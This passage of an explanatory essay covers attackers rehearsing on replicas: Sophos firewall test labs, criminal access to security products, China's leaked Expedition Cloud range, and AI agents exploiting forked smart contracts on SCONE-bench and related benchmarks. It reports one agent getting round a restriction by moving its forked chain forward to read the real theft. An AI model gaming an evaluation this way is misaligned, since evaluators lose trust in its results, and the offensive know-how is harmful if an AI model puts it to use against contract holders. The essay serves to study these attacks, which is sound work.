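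The serial numbers of the physical devices led to a legitimate Sophos partner, which had bought them new. Sophos thinks the attackers got them second-hand. That would have kept the attackers' names out of Sophos's sales records, but second-hand firewalls still send telemetry.

Other test devices ran on trial licences, registered under the name "gbigmao". On a firewall in Chengdu, Sophos found test inputs from February 2020 for an attack that reached its customers in April. Sophos concluded with medium confidence that the device belonged to a research institute of Sichuan Silence, a Chengdu security company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware* later announced an indictment accusing Guan Tianfeng and others at the company of developing, testing and deploying that attack. According to OCCRP's *U.S. Hits Chinese Cyber Firm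 for Critical Infrastructure Attack*, Guan used the name GbigMao and worked with devices his employer provided. No court has tried the case.

### The clean-up that failed

The April attack, which Sophos named Asnarök, used a zero-day to install data-stealing malware on about 81,000 firewalls, according to the indictment. An automated routine was supposed to remove the traces, but a bug stopped it from working on certain firmware versions, leaving a strange value in a field that administrators could see. Sophos received reports of the value on 22 April. The next day it sent out a hotfix, a small patch that most of its firewalls install automatically. The hotfix closed the vulnerability, removed the malware Sophos had identified and made the firewalls send back more telemetry.

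The exploit had transferred very well from the lab to the live targets, but in testing the attackers had missed a fault in the clean-up routine. Sophos's account doesn't show whether they never ran the routine on those versions or ran it and failed to notice what it left behind. An exploit can run successfully and still leave traces that an administrator might notice, so the attackers had to test the clean-up separately on every version their targets might be running.

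A mass attack makes such a gap much more dangerous to the attacker. Let *q* be the chance that an attacked device keeps a visible trace and that its administrator reports it. If the attacker hits *n* devices and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one administrator reports the attack is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is one in ten thousand. The chance of a report is about 0.1% for an attack on ten firewalls and more than 99.9% for an attack on 81,000. An attacker targeting one organisation's firewall can test on the single version it runs, but an attacker targeting everyone's firewalls needs the attack to work on nearly every version.

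Sophos reports that from 2021 the attackers mostly turned from mass attacks to selected targets. In May 2023 it found a backdoor (a hidden way back in) on a firewall at a government intelligence agency, and the same malware on a virtual firewall in Shanghai that probably belonged to the attackers. The virtual firewall's firmware had changed often, but when Sophos last observed it, it was running the same old version as the agency's firewall, so it looks like a replica set up to match that one victim. Even so, Sophos thinks the intruders installed the backdoor with valid administrator passwords, which they could not have got by practising on a virtual firewall.

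### Changing a live attack

Brandt's *Asnarök attackers twice modified attack midstream* reconstructs how the attackers changed their method twice after the April hotfix, while the attack was still running. They had built in a fallback that would act if a certain temporary file disappeared. The firewall deletes such files when it restarts, so an administrator who responded by rebooting would have triggered the fallback. Once the hotfixes were going out, the attackers added ransomware to the fallback, which would encrypt the victim's files so that they could demand payment. But the hotfix removed the fallback without restarting the firewall.

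The attackers then moved the ransomware to an earlier stage of the attack, replacing a data-stealing program, so that the ransomware could run without a restart. This failed too, because the hotfix had already closed the vulnerability they needed to get in. Brandt infers the attackers' reasons from the order of the changes, but the indictment also says that they altered the malware after Sophos intervened and that their attempts at encryption failed.

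The attackers evidently knew what happens when the firewall restarts, which they could have learned by testing their own. They couldn't learn from it how Sophos would respond to an attack on tens of thousands of customers, and they had prepared for a different response. They improvised on live targets, doing work they would normally have done in the lab, while Sophos was changing those targets.

### The next two exploits

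The attackers lost a zero-day and the servers behind the attack when it failed in April, but they already had the exploit that Sophos later traced to 9 April. On 17 June they began using it indiscriminately on firewalls whose web portal was open to the internet. They had also learned from the April failure. Sophos had neutralised the April malware, which took commands from a server, by getting control of the web domains it used. The June malware contacted no server and waited for incoming commands. It returned an error to anyone without the password, which made it hard for outsiders to find, and it was so small that analysts could learn little from it about what the attackers wanted.

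But the telemetry that Sophos had added in April helped it find the second vulnerability quickly, and it began issuing hotfixes on 25 June, eight days after the mass attack started. An attacker with several exploits can therefore continue after losing one, but the defender will be better prepared for the next.

Sophos had meanwhile built an implant, a hidden program that could collect files and logs from a firewall without the user seeing any sign of it. The company intended it only for devices that it was highly confident belonged to people doing malicious research. On 9 July, Sophos installed the implant on a gbigmao device and watched someone write and run a simple script. On 27 July, it installed the implant on a group of these devices and soon saw someone working on an exploit it didn't know. The exploit gained full control of the firewall directly, without the noisy second step that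 earlier exploits had needed, and left few traces.

Sophos retrieved the exploit, reproduced it and searched its customers' firewalls. By 28 July it had found two victims, a law firm and an IT services company. On 30 July it patched all vulnerable devices. It knew that the attackers read its support pages about patches, so it hid the important fix among several minor ones. The implant probably prevented much wider use of the exploit, but it came too late to protect the two companies.

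Sophos saw several other attacks in preparation, as well as some that it recognised only afterwards.

| What Sophos found on test devices | When | On real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs for the April attack | From February 2020; discovered on 24 April | Attack detected on 22 April |
| The June exploit | 9 April 2020; discovered after the mass attack began | Mass attack from 17 June |
| The exploit seen through the implant | Discovered on 27 July 2020 | Two victims, found by 28 July |
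| A rootkit (malware that hides itself) based on older code | Retrieved in August 2020 | No other copy found |
| A rootkit disguised as a Sophos file | Tested on 18 February 2022; linked to the test devices later | A government department, its technology partner and a military hospital |
| A bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system) | August 2022, on a device already under watch | Never seen in use |

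The early discoveries came from devices that Sophos had already linked to attackers. Until it made such a link, its records were mainly useful for explaining attacks that had already happened. For example, one version of the disguised rootkit on the test devices was identical to the file on the victims' firewalls. The attackers had evidently tested the same file they used, but Sophos established this only afterward.

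The evidence is biased because Sophos sells the firewalls and can describe only the labs it found. Its account would miss any group that never connected its test devices to the internet, and nobody knows how many such groups there are.

### How criminals get security products

Ransomware gangs test for a different purpose, mostly to learn whether a victim's security software will recognise their malware. Leaked chats from the Conti gang show that this was a regular job there. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group*, "crypters" altered the malware to make it harder to recognise and worked closely with "testers", who ran the altered version against known security products. Krebs on Security (2022) found that Conti budgeted several thousand dollars a month for security tools, partly for this continuous testing and partly to protect itself.

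Buying the products was sometimes difficult. Jones's *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers* describes how the Conti gang signed up for a free trial of Sophos's endpoint product, and on 27 May 2020 tried to buy the full version in the name of DocSoft, a fictitious firm in Kyiv. Sophos found the account suspicious and asked for a video call, and Conti abandoned the purchase. Conti's chats suggest that it wanted the licence because the product kept blocking its malware.

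Varonis' *ContiLeaks* reports that Conti had similar trouble with another endpoint product, VMware Carbon Black, and appears to have turned to an outside business for help. Check Point Research also found at least one case in which a third party bought a security product for the gang and charged it a large premium. Krebs on Security gives figures for a similar purchase of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating intrusions that Conti used to attack networks. Conti spent $60,000, half of which apparently went to the company that secretly bought the licence.

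Later gangs found other ways to get these products. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* describes a group called Nitrogen that imitates real companies, using similar web domains and email addresses, to buy genuine licences from small resellers that don't check their customers closely. Leaked material from another gang, Black Basta, showed that it tested against four vendors' products before launching attacks. Criminals also rent test environments from one another.

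Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, says that buying enterprise security products isn't straightforward for criminals. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that getting them was never the hard part, because copies turn up in customer trials, on university download sites and in public code repositories. The Conti case fits both views. A video call was enough to stop one purchase, but a gang with money and patience could approach another vendor or pay someone else to buy. Sales checks make a replica slower and more expensive to get, but rarely impossible.

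Jones says Sophos does not try to block every suspicious product trial, because doing so would also turn away honest customers and because people who test malware on its products give the company useful intelligence.

### An extortionist's test machines

Investigators at Palo Alto Networks got this kind of intelligence by accident. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes an extortion attempt against a client of the company. The attackers had bought access to the client's network from a broker. While investigating, the team noticed two computers that the client didn't recognise. Both ran old versions of Cortex XDR, Palo Alto's endpoint product, and the attackers were using them to test a tool for disabling security software.

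The agents, the parts of the product installed on these computers, were connected to the Cortex XDR system of the client the attackers were trying to extort. The investigators therefore had some access to the two test machines, as they would to the client's own computers. Thomas and colleagues don't explain where the attackers got the agents. If they took them from the client's network, their replica was very relevant to the attack.

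On one machine the investigators found several copies of the disabling tool, a list of internet addresses with passwords, an installer for another vendor's endpoint product, and videos of the tool working against various products. The same videos appeared in advertisements on criminal forums, where someone calling themselves KernelMode sold the tool by subscription. A name visible in the videos and an expense form from a company in Kazakhstan led the investigators to a programmer.

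Thomas and colleagues have moderate confidence that this person was at least one of the people behind KernelMode. They can't say that the programmer carried out the attack, because several people may have shared the machine, and they saw no sign that it was used in the attack beyond testing. The access is also weak evidence of how well the tool worked, because the attackers never tried to deploy ransomware on the client's network. The investigators could only speculate that the attackers had lost access first.

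### Whether vendors should watch

Vendors that watch attackers through their own products face objections even if the attacker installed the software voluntarily. In 2025 the security company Huntress published what it had seen on the computer of an attacker who had signed up for a trial of its product. Critics quoted by SC Media called this an invasion of privacy, and one security executive asked whether a private firm should keep collecting such intelligence or alert the authorities. Huntress replied in *How an Attacker’s Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look Inside* that endpoint products need to monitor activity to detect threats, and that its terms of service describe this. Techzine reported that others defended the company, saying it had looked closely only after seeing signs of malware.

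Sophos's implant is harder to defend on those grounds. People who buy an endpoint product expect it to watch for malicious files, whereas the implant was an extra program that Sophos secretly installed on firewalls it chose. SecurityWeek's *Sophos Used Custom Implants to Surveil Chinese Hackers Targeting Firewall Zero-Days* also reports that the company consulted lawyers first. But Sophos itself judged who deserved to be watched, and a mistake would have exposed an innocent person's files.

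Such a mistake is possible because honest researchers also restore snapshots, buy used equipment and write exploits so that they can report vulnerabilities. In March 2022 Sophos paid an anonymous researcher $20,000 for reporting a zero-day, then discovered that attackers had already been using it and came to suspect that the researcher was connected to them. In the implant's favour, the July 2020 exploit was already in use against two companies, and Sophos patched it three days after seeing it. This is a good argument for watching devices already tied to an attack, but a weak one for watching everyone whose firewall looks like part of a lab.

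### Keeping a replica from reporting

Attackers can prevent most of this by cutting the replica off from its maker. Uren explains that the test environments criminals rent out sit behind firewalls, so a security product that detects malware can't send a copy to the vendor. Some attackers haven't taken this precaution. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a group it calls SandCat had installed Kaspersky antivirus software on the computers it used to develop malware, and had left telemetry on. According to Vice's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC*, the software sent suspicious files to Kaspersky whenever the developers ran a test. It also scanned the memory sticks on which new exploits arrived.

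Kaspersky believes that SandCat belongs to Uzbekistan's intelligence service. Kaspersky researcher Brian Bartholomew told Vice that the company probably got one exploit before SandCat had used it. Bartholomew's *Who is SandCat* reports that monitoring the group revealed four Windows zero-days within four months. Groups that Kaspersky linked to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used some of the same exploits, and they also lost them when the vulnerabilities were patched. An attacker who buys shared exploits can therefore lose them because another customer tests carelessly.

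Switching off the telemetry may not be enough, because some products depend on their maker's servers to work. Scan4You, a criminal service that ran from 2009 to 2017, let customers check their malware against more than 35 antivirus products and promised not to send reports to the vendors. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* shows that this was untrue. The service usually kept the products from sending files back, but it also let customers check whether Trend Micro was blocking a web address, and each check went to Trend Micro's servers.

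In 2012 Trend Micro noticed that someone in Latvia was checking the addresses of new exploits against its live ratings minutes before criminals used them. It logged such requests for years and shared what it learned with the FBI, which arrested two of the main suspects in 2017. The service's operators could hardly have offered the check without exposing it to Trend Micro, because they had no copy of the ratings to query.

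Isolation therefore hinders some attackers more than others. A flaw in a firewall's web portal works the same way whether or not the firewall can connect to its maker's servers, so an attacker developing an exploit for it loses little by keeping the test device offline. The main difficulties are getting a working licence and the right firmware versions without drawing attention. An attacker who runs the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device, may not need to register a device.

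Hiding from an endpoint product is harder to practise offline. Elze notes that these products combine rules stored on the computer with lookups on the vendor's servers, and that some provide weaker protection or send less telemetry when they lose that connection. Malware that evades an isolated copy may therefore be detected by a connected one. The isolated copy also stops receiving updates, while the vendor keeps updating the victim's. Connecting the copy makes the test more reliable but may reveal the attack to the vendor.

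Vendors can force the same choice. SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its installation credentials and revokes them, which leaves the attacker with an agent cut off from the rest of the product. Police can also shut down shared test services, so that all their customers lose their replica at once. CyberScoop (2025) reported that an international operation took one such service, AVCheck, offline in May 2025.

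Language models now let attackers learn more about an endpoint product without running it. Elze's team used them to study five commercial products, and work that had taken skilled specialists weeks took days. These products have to store many of their detection criteria on the computer they protect, so someone with a copy can read them offline without alerting the vendor. The models' conclusions still needed checking, and if an attacker checks them by running malware against a connected product, the product may send the malware to the vendor.

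## Expedition Cloud: copying whole foreign networks

An attacker who has bought the same firewall and endpoint product as an electricity company still knows little about the company's network. It may contain thousands of machines, and the company's staff decided how to connect them, who can log in where and which old servers to keep running. An attacker can't buy this information and has to find it out before building a replica, but much of it exists only inside the network.

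Governments practise attack and defence on cyber ranges, which are networks of machines built for the purpose. Leaked files from a Chinese security company describe a range called Expedition Cloud, which was meant to hold replicas of networks in countries near China. The files describe in unusual detail how a state might rehearse an attack on a whole network, but they don't show whether anyone later carried one out.

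### What a range has to copy

Most ranges consist of virtual machines. In *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese ranges for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary (2022) explains that these machines are cheap to license, so a range can grow large at little extra cost. The operator chooses how the machines connect, which operating systems they run and what defences they have. The best ranges aim to simulate real networks, but few succeed, and a close approximation is enough for most users.

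It is good enough for a student, who can learn lateral movement on an invented network. An attacker preparing for one organisation needs more. A copied firewall is accurate if it runs the right version with similar settings, whereas a plan for crossing a network depends on many separate facts, for example that an engineer's password also works on a control-room server. If the plan depends on *n* facts, and the attacker's map has each one right with chance *a*, independently of the others, the plan fits the real network with chance

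*a*^*n*.

The chance that all ten facts are right is 60% if the map is 95% accurate, and 90% if it is 99% accurate. This chance is a rough estimate of *t*, the chance of transfer in the earlier model.

### How the files came out

The blog NetAskari first reported the leak in *Critical strike*. The cybersecurity researcher Marc Hofer writes the blog, according to Yee (2026), in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*. Recorded Future News followed in February 2026 with *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, published in The Record. Its reporter reviewed the files and interviewed outside specialists.

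Nanjing Saining Network Technologies, known in English as CyberPeace, built the range. The company advertises its links to the Chinese government and military. Malware had infected a computer that one of its developers shared with his wife, and files from it apparently ended up on an unsecured file server. The server held source code, patches, work reports and the couple's personal files. The specialists were highly confident that the collection was genuine because it was so large, complex and varied.

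Sophos found its attackers' test firewalls partly because the firewalls sent back telemetry. CyberPeace designed Expedition Cloud to prevent leaks from the range itself, but this didn't protect the design documents on a developer's home computer. NetAskari describes an internal network that stores the templates, attack tools and recordings, and an external network where the simulated targets run on virtual servers. Devices that pass data in only one direction sit between the two, so an intruder in the external network can't easily extract anything from the internal one.

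The files include a photograph of a paper brief listing the customer's requirements, with no letterhead, insignia or signature. Some of its sensitive words mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, possibly to get past keyword searches. The requirements include support for 300 users and 10,000 simultaneous connections, and a library of templates for building environments that closely resemble the critical infrastructure of "major adversaries in the South China Sea and Indochina Peninsula". The brief lists products from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper as the main targets. An attacker can buy those products, so a template has to add the way a particular organisation has put them together.

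### Two groups and a full recording

The templates cover networks used for power, energy transmission and transport, as well as smart-home systems. According to The Record, an exercise starts with a reconnaissance group, which identifies the systems on the network, the services they expose and possible entry points. An attack group then uses this information to choose an entry point and a route to the exercise's objective, and tries to reach it.

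The platform logs network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions in enough detail for analysts to replay the whole operation. In the files, these logs are the main product of an exercise, more important than any skill the operators gain. The files also mention "weapon images", which seem to be virtual machines set up in advance as standard workstations for the attackers.

This arrangement makes each exercise more like a controlled experiment. The template returns the target to the same starting state, and the standard workstation gives every team the same tools, so differences between runs come mostly from the teams' choices. Analysts can compare several routes and keep the best, whereas an intruder on a live network follows one route and never learns how the others would have gone.

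Analysts could also check the reconnaissance group's work, because whoever built the template knows what is on the replica and can compare the group's map with it. They would have no such reference for a real foreign network.

### Rehearsal or training

Several specialists who spoke to The Record thought Expedition Cloud was for rehearsing particular operations, more than for training people to attack networks in general. Allar Vallaots is chief operating officer of CR14, the Estonian range that NATO's Locked Shields exercise uses. He said builders separate networks this strictly when they work with something classified or with real operational tools, which suggested to him "rehearsing here more than training". Eugenio Benincasa, a China specialist at ETH Zurich, saw the imitation of critical infrastructure as a step beyond earlier Chinese ranges. The importance of the logs also suggests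 rehearsal, since a training course would be judged by what its students had learned.

The strict separation is fairly weak evidence, because a state may also want to train people on secret tools. The templates are better evidence, because the files refer to "the real network environments" of China's main opponents in the region, which a general hacking course wouldn't need. But a template could also show how power companies in a region usually build their networks, which would be enough for training, and The Record names no specific network that a template copies. The platform probably served both purposes. A layout diagram that NetAskari found lists individual training, team training and vulnerability research among its uses.

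It isn't certain which part of the Chinese state ordered the system. NetAskari concludes that it was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The files include a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments, and one internet address in them was once paired with a web domain of the Sichuan police. The specialists The Record consulted also considered other buyers possible, including military units and regional bureaux of the Ministry of State Security, and thought CyberPeace might have sold the platform to several customers. Although, as Dakota Cary put it, "we don't see the purchase order", the specialists saw no alternative to state involvement.

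The files don't describe specific missions, and no published evidence links the range to a real attack. CyberPeace and the Chinese embassy in London did not answer The Record's questions. China's foreign ministry had recently responded to a separate British accusation by saying that the country opposes hacking.

### Li Jianhua's proposal

The leak reminded Cary, who now works at the security company SentinelOne, of an article from 2018 by Li Jianhua. Li is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and runs a laboratory with military ties that studies AI for cyber attack and defence. The article was about training security staff. In Cary's survey, Li's main point about ranges is that it is critically important to be able to recreate networks quickly, which can help in planning attacks. Cary described the resulting method to The Record in more detail:

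1. Intruders get into a network and map it.
2. Engineers rebuild the network on a range.
3. Operators practise there.
4. The operators return to the real network some time later and move through it quickly, because they already know what it contains.

Cary says Li's aim was to recreate networks and practise on them. Cary adds the later return himself, to explain what this makes possible. Li also wanted ranges kept separate so that their owners could completely destroy sensitive information afterwards. This resembles the strict separation in Expedition Cloud, but nobody has shown that its designers followed the article.

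Cary expects rehearsal to help by reducing "time on target". Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing the intruders in each hour of an attack. Intruders who need 20 hours because they have to work out their route on the live network have a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of staying unnoticed. If practice shortens this to four hours, the chance rises to 81%. Rehearsal can therefore help even when every step would have worked without it.

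### Ranges in other countries

Most of China's many cyber ranges don't seem to be meant for attacking foreign networks. Cary found in 2022 that 19 of the country's 34 provinces had built or were building ranges, and examined five ranges with ties to the military or security services. Chinese organisations use ranges to teach students, check products and practise defending critical infrastructure. Policymakers were also promoting "digital twin ranges", which reproduce a city's actual network so that its defenders can practise. A city can build such a twin from its own records, without breaking into a network.

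Some work was closer to attack planning. A cyber range in Guiyang had facilities for emulating industrial hardware, and a publication linked to the industry ministry praised the range's role in national offensive and defensive exercises. Cary warned that Chinese teams might attack organisations abroad after practising on replicas of their networks. The files that later leaked contained explicit Chinese language about targeting foreign networks, the first that outside analysts had seen, as far as Cary knew.

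Private companies do much of this work. *Simulation Meets Reality*, by Danowski and Benincasa, counts 120 Chinese firms that provide cyber ranges or attack-and-defence exercises. One is Sichuan Silence, the employer of the man indicted over the 2020 attack on Sophos firewalls.

The United States rehearses on ranges too. Its defence research agency, DARPA, developed a National Cyber Range that could quickly imitate complicated defence and commercial networks, according to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). The range has since grown into a group of linked sites. Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists mission rehearsal among the range's purposes and says the work should improve "the effectiveness of our offensive capabilities". C4ISRNET's *Here's what the Pentagon's persistent cyber training platform might look like* (2017) quotes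 Lieutenant General Paul Nakasone, then head of the US Army's cyber command, saying he wanted a new training platform to replicate networks he had to defend and also "a network that I have to get into". This is very close to Li's idea, though Nakasone was describing a wish and named no network.

Leaked files from the Moscow company NTC Vulkan, dated 2016 to 2020, describe contracts with Russian intelligence, including the military hacking unit known as Sandworm. SC Media's *Russian IT firm's work on hacking tools implied in leaked documents* describes one project, Krystal-2B, as a simulation platform for preparing attacks on transport and utility systems, and reports no clear sign that anyone had used the planned capabilities. In *Analyzing the Russian Vulkan Files Leak for Impacts to ICS/OT Operations*, Dragos considers it unlikely that the company's tools were only for testing or training.

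### Getting the map

To build the replica, attackers must first map the live network. They have nothing to practise on yet, and they can trigger an alarm as easily as any other intruders, so the irreversibility objection applies in full to this reconnaissance. If the defenders notice and change the network, the part already mapped also becomes out of date.

Mapping a network can still be safer than attacking it, because intruders who only look around can take their time and don't have to break anything. A state can also begin years before it needs the map. Recorded Future (2022) judged that China very likely sees network reconnaissance as a constant form of struggle. US authorities have warned of Chinese intrusions into American gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013, without saying that the intruders attacked the pipelines, and Cary cites later reports of Chinese hackers on parts of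 India's electricity grid. Such intrusions could supply maps for a range, though nobody has shown that these did.

Part of a map may come from outside the target network. Cary notes that stolen data can be enough to recreate an industrial network. Attackers might steal such data from a contractor without ever touching the control network. They would then know the network only as the stolen documents describe it, and its operators may have changed it since.

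A state might also test its methods on live networks. Temple-Raston, in *China may be rehearsing a digital siege, Taiwan warns*, reports a speech in which Yuh-Jye Lee, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, said that operations like those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to China, "may serve as real-world testing" for paralysing infrastructure. Lee's assessment was cautious, and his government considers itself the next target. If he is right, ranges have not replaced practice on real systems.

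### How a map goes out of date

The target's administrators replace machines, close accounts and install updates without knowing that a foreign team has rehearsed on a copy of the earlier network. The copy does not change with the network. According to slides about the American National Cyber Range from NDIA, a defence industry association, the assets on a cyber range change rapidly, while those on a traditional weapons range change slowly.

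The effect can be large even if each part of the network changes slowly. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts from a map that was 99% accurate when the intruders drew it, and each fact has a 1% chance of changing in any month. The last column of the table is the chance that the plan still fits the network, multiplied by the 81% chance of staying unnoticed for four hours.

| Age of the map | Plan still fits the network | Plan fits and intruders stay unnoticed |
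|---|---|---|
| New | 90% | 74% |
| 6 months | 49% | 40% |
| 12 months | 27% | 22% |
| 24 months | 8% | 7% |

Intruders without a rehearsed plan had a 36% chance of staying unnoticed while they found their own way through the network. If they always find a way eventually, the rehearsed plan loses its advantage after about seven months. This estimate understates the value of rehearsal, because a good team whose plan fails will improvise and will still know much of the network. Changes to real networks also tend to come in batches. A company that replaces its whole login system can ruin a plan in a weekend, while an old control network may stay the same for years.

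Attackers can update the map only by revisiting the network or stealing newer records. Rebuilding the virtual machines afterwards is easy, but each visit gives the defenders another chance to notice the attackers. The design documents for Expedition Cloud date from around 2021, so any template made then would have needed several such updates to be useful in 2026.

### Practising without defenders

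The Record reports that the files emphasize how to evaluate the reconnaissance and attack groups but specify no role for defenders. However, the layout diagram described by NetAskari includes "red/blue team confrontations", exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. So CyberPeace seems to have planned for defenders on the platform, even if the exercises in the files don't assign them a task. Defenders apparently had a larger role on the Russian platform, since LevelBlue describes its scenarios as using both offensive and defensive actions.

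If nobody defends the replica, a run can count as a success even if it would have raised an alarm on the real network. The range can record that the attack group reached a server and how long it took, but not that a night-shift engineer would have found the login strange and phoned a colleague. Engineers can add some of what is missing by installing the same security products and simulating users. C4ISRNET describes an American platform with simulated people who write Word documents, so that intruders have ordinary activity to hide in. Human defenders would make the test harder still, but they would be the attacker's colleagues, with different habits from the foreign company's staff, and by the third run they would know what to expect.

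A virtual network also leaves out the machinery. Cary notes that ranges for industrial systems often include real industrial hardware, but rebuilding a whole network that way is uncommon. The simulated targets in Expedition Cloud ran on virtual servers, so a team could practise reaching the computers that control a power station without learning what its turbines would do. The team would need physical equipment to learn that, like the centrifuges Israel reportedly ran at Dimona.

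### Using the logs to automate attacks

Cary told The Record that the end goal of recording so much was to automate attacks on networks. Vallaots expects that an AI system could use the measurements to find routes and bottlenecks much faster than people can. He compared it to a chess computer, which tries different lines and picks the best, and said such a system could then carry out the attack without human help. The reporting on the leak doesn't show that CyberPeace or its customer has trained an AI system on the logs.

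Cary's survey describes other researchers who use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to find the route through a recreated network that is least likely to attract the defenders' attention. The program needs a score for how suspicious each step would look, and on a range without defenders, someone has to make up that score. The program may then learn routes that score well but that real defenders would notice.

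The chess comparison fails at the same point. A chess program practises under exactly the rules that apply in a match, so what it learns transfers. The Record itself notes that cyber operations have no fixed rules and involve far more variables, including human behaviour. An AI system trained on logs from thousands of runs would learn a great deal about the replica, including things no human team had noticed. It would also learn the map's mistakes, and could not recognise them until it reached the real network.

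## Smart contracts: targets that can be copied exactly

Attackers who want to copy a foreign network first have to find out what it contains, but on a public blockchain they can look this up. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which add new transactions in batches called blocks. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it by fixed rules, without anyone approving each payment. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrencies, which is known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. A mistake in a contract's rules can let a stranger take all the money it holds.

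The contract's code and state (its balances and settings) are public. Anyone can copy the chain as it stood at a given block, which is called forking, and run the copy on a private computer to see what a transaction would yield. The copy includes the other contracts that the target interacts with, and their balances. Some developers publish only compiled code, which is harder to read, but the copy is just as exact because the compiled code is what runs. In the model from the first section, the chance *t* that an attack transfers from the replica to the live target should be close to 100%.

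Failing on the live chain is cheap too. A transaction either completes or the blockchain undoes all of its steps, so an attacker who makes the transaction conditional on a profit may lose only a fee if something goes wrong. The same rule makes flash loans possible. These let an attacker who isn't rich borrow a very large sum, which they must repay within the same transaction. If they can't, the blockchain undoes the loan along with everything else.

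Smart contracts therefore best support the reply to the irreversibility objection. The attacker can practise on an exact copy, and even the live target returns to its previous state after a failed attempt. The victim, however, cannot undo a successful attack, because nobody can reverse a completed transaction.

### SCONE-bench

In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the benchmark forks the blockchain at a set block inside an isolated environment. An agent gets the contract's source code, a million units of the chain's own currency, and tools for writing and running transactions. It has an hour to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. A verifier runs the script and checks whether the agent's balance has grown by at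 least 0.1 units, a threshold that rules out tiny trading gains.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated money. The models' training data probably described some of the real thefts from these contracts, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that were robbed after the training data ended. The three strongest models together exploited 19 of these (55.8%), for up to $4.6 million.

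*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in May 2026 with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, succeeded on all 12 and took about $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. The paper also describes Mythos Preview's lead on exploits for ordinary software.

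The researchers calculate these dollar figures by multiplying the agent's gain in the chain's own currency by the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. The result depends partly on how thoroughly the agent empties a contract. On one problem in the first version, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack other pools of money with the same flaw. But the result depends mostly on how much money the contracts held, and two of the 19 contracts made up 92% of the total value.

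The $35 million probably has the same problem. One of the 12 contracts belonged to Truebit, which lost $26.44 million in the real theft, according to The Record. If Mythos Preview took as much, Truebit accounts for about three-quarters of its total. Only one other model, Opus 4.7, exploited that contract. Cheng and colleagues report that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months in Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, but such a trend can jump when one model exploits one rich contract. Exploiting all 12 contracts is better evidence of ability, although the sample is small and every contract was already known to be vulnerable.

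### Why the best of eight tries counts

Both versions of SCONE-bench give a model eight tries at each contract and keep the best. A real attacker can do the same by running each try on a forked chain, seeing what it yields, and sending only the most profitable one to the live chain. This scoring would be misleading for an attack on a live network, where the intruder may get only one try and can't pick the best of several.

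If a model succeeds in a quarter of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. The attacker pays only for the eight runs. The ordinary programming tests that Stroebl and colleagues studied accepted many wrong answers, which limited how much extra tries could help. For smart contracts, the verifier runs the actual contracts and balances, so it should accept very few exploits that would fail on the live chain at that moment. Nobody has measured this directly with the agents' exploits, because the researchers ran them only in simulation.

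Failed attempts also help the agent improve. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that tests each draft exploit on a forked chain and gives the agent feedback on whether it made money, what happened at each step and why it failed. A1 was run with six models on 36 past thefts. The strongest model, o3-pro, succeeded on the first test in 13.9% of runs and within five tests in 54.2%. In one run, the first draft failed because the agent lacked permission for a step. The second draft got past this step but produced tokens that it couldn't sell, and the third found another way to turn them into money. A1's 432 runs cost $335 in total.

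### Tests built from old thefts

Past thefts can be misleading test cases, because the thief's own transaction is on the blockchain for anyone to read. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, two engineers at the venture capital firm a16z crypto gave an agent running GPT-5.4 twenty past cases of price manipulation, in which an attacker briefly distorts a price that a contract relies on. The agent exploited ten, which misled the engineers until they found that it had been looking up what happened after the chosen block and studying the real attack. Once they blocked this, it exploited two.

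In one case it got around the restriction by moving its local copy of the chain to a later date, reading the attack there, and moving the copy back.

With guidance that the engineers had drawn from the same twenty thefts, the agent exploited fourteen. In every failed case it had found the flaw but couldn't turn it into a profit. Sometimes it had the right plan but gave up because it wrongly calculated that the plan wouldn't be profitable, so it didn't benefit from being able to retry. Lowering the required profit from $10,000 to $100 made it more persistent and more successful. A stronger model may not give up so early. One of the 12 thefts in the SCONE-bench update was a price manipulation of this kind, on a platform called Makina, and Mythos Preview was the only model to reproduce it.

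Benchmarks differ in how much of the blockchain they copy. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents 117 vulnerabilities, most from public code-auditing competitions. The benchmark puts the contracts on a new, empty blockchain instead of a fork, sometimes with stand-ins for the contracts around them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, against 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The agents did better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them all or fixing them, which OpenAI links to the exploit tasks' explicit goal of continuing until the money is gone. But OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, found that at least four of the vulnerabilities labelled as severe could not be exploited in practice.

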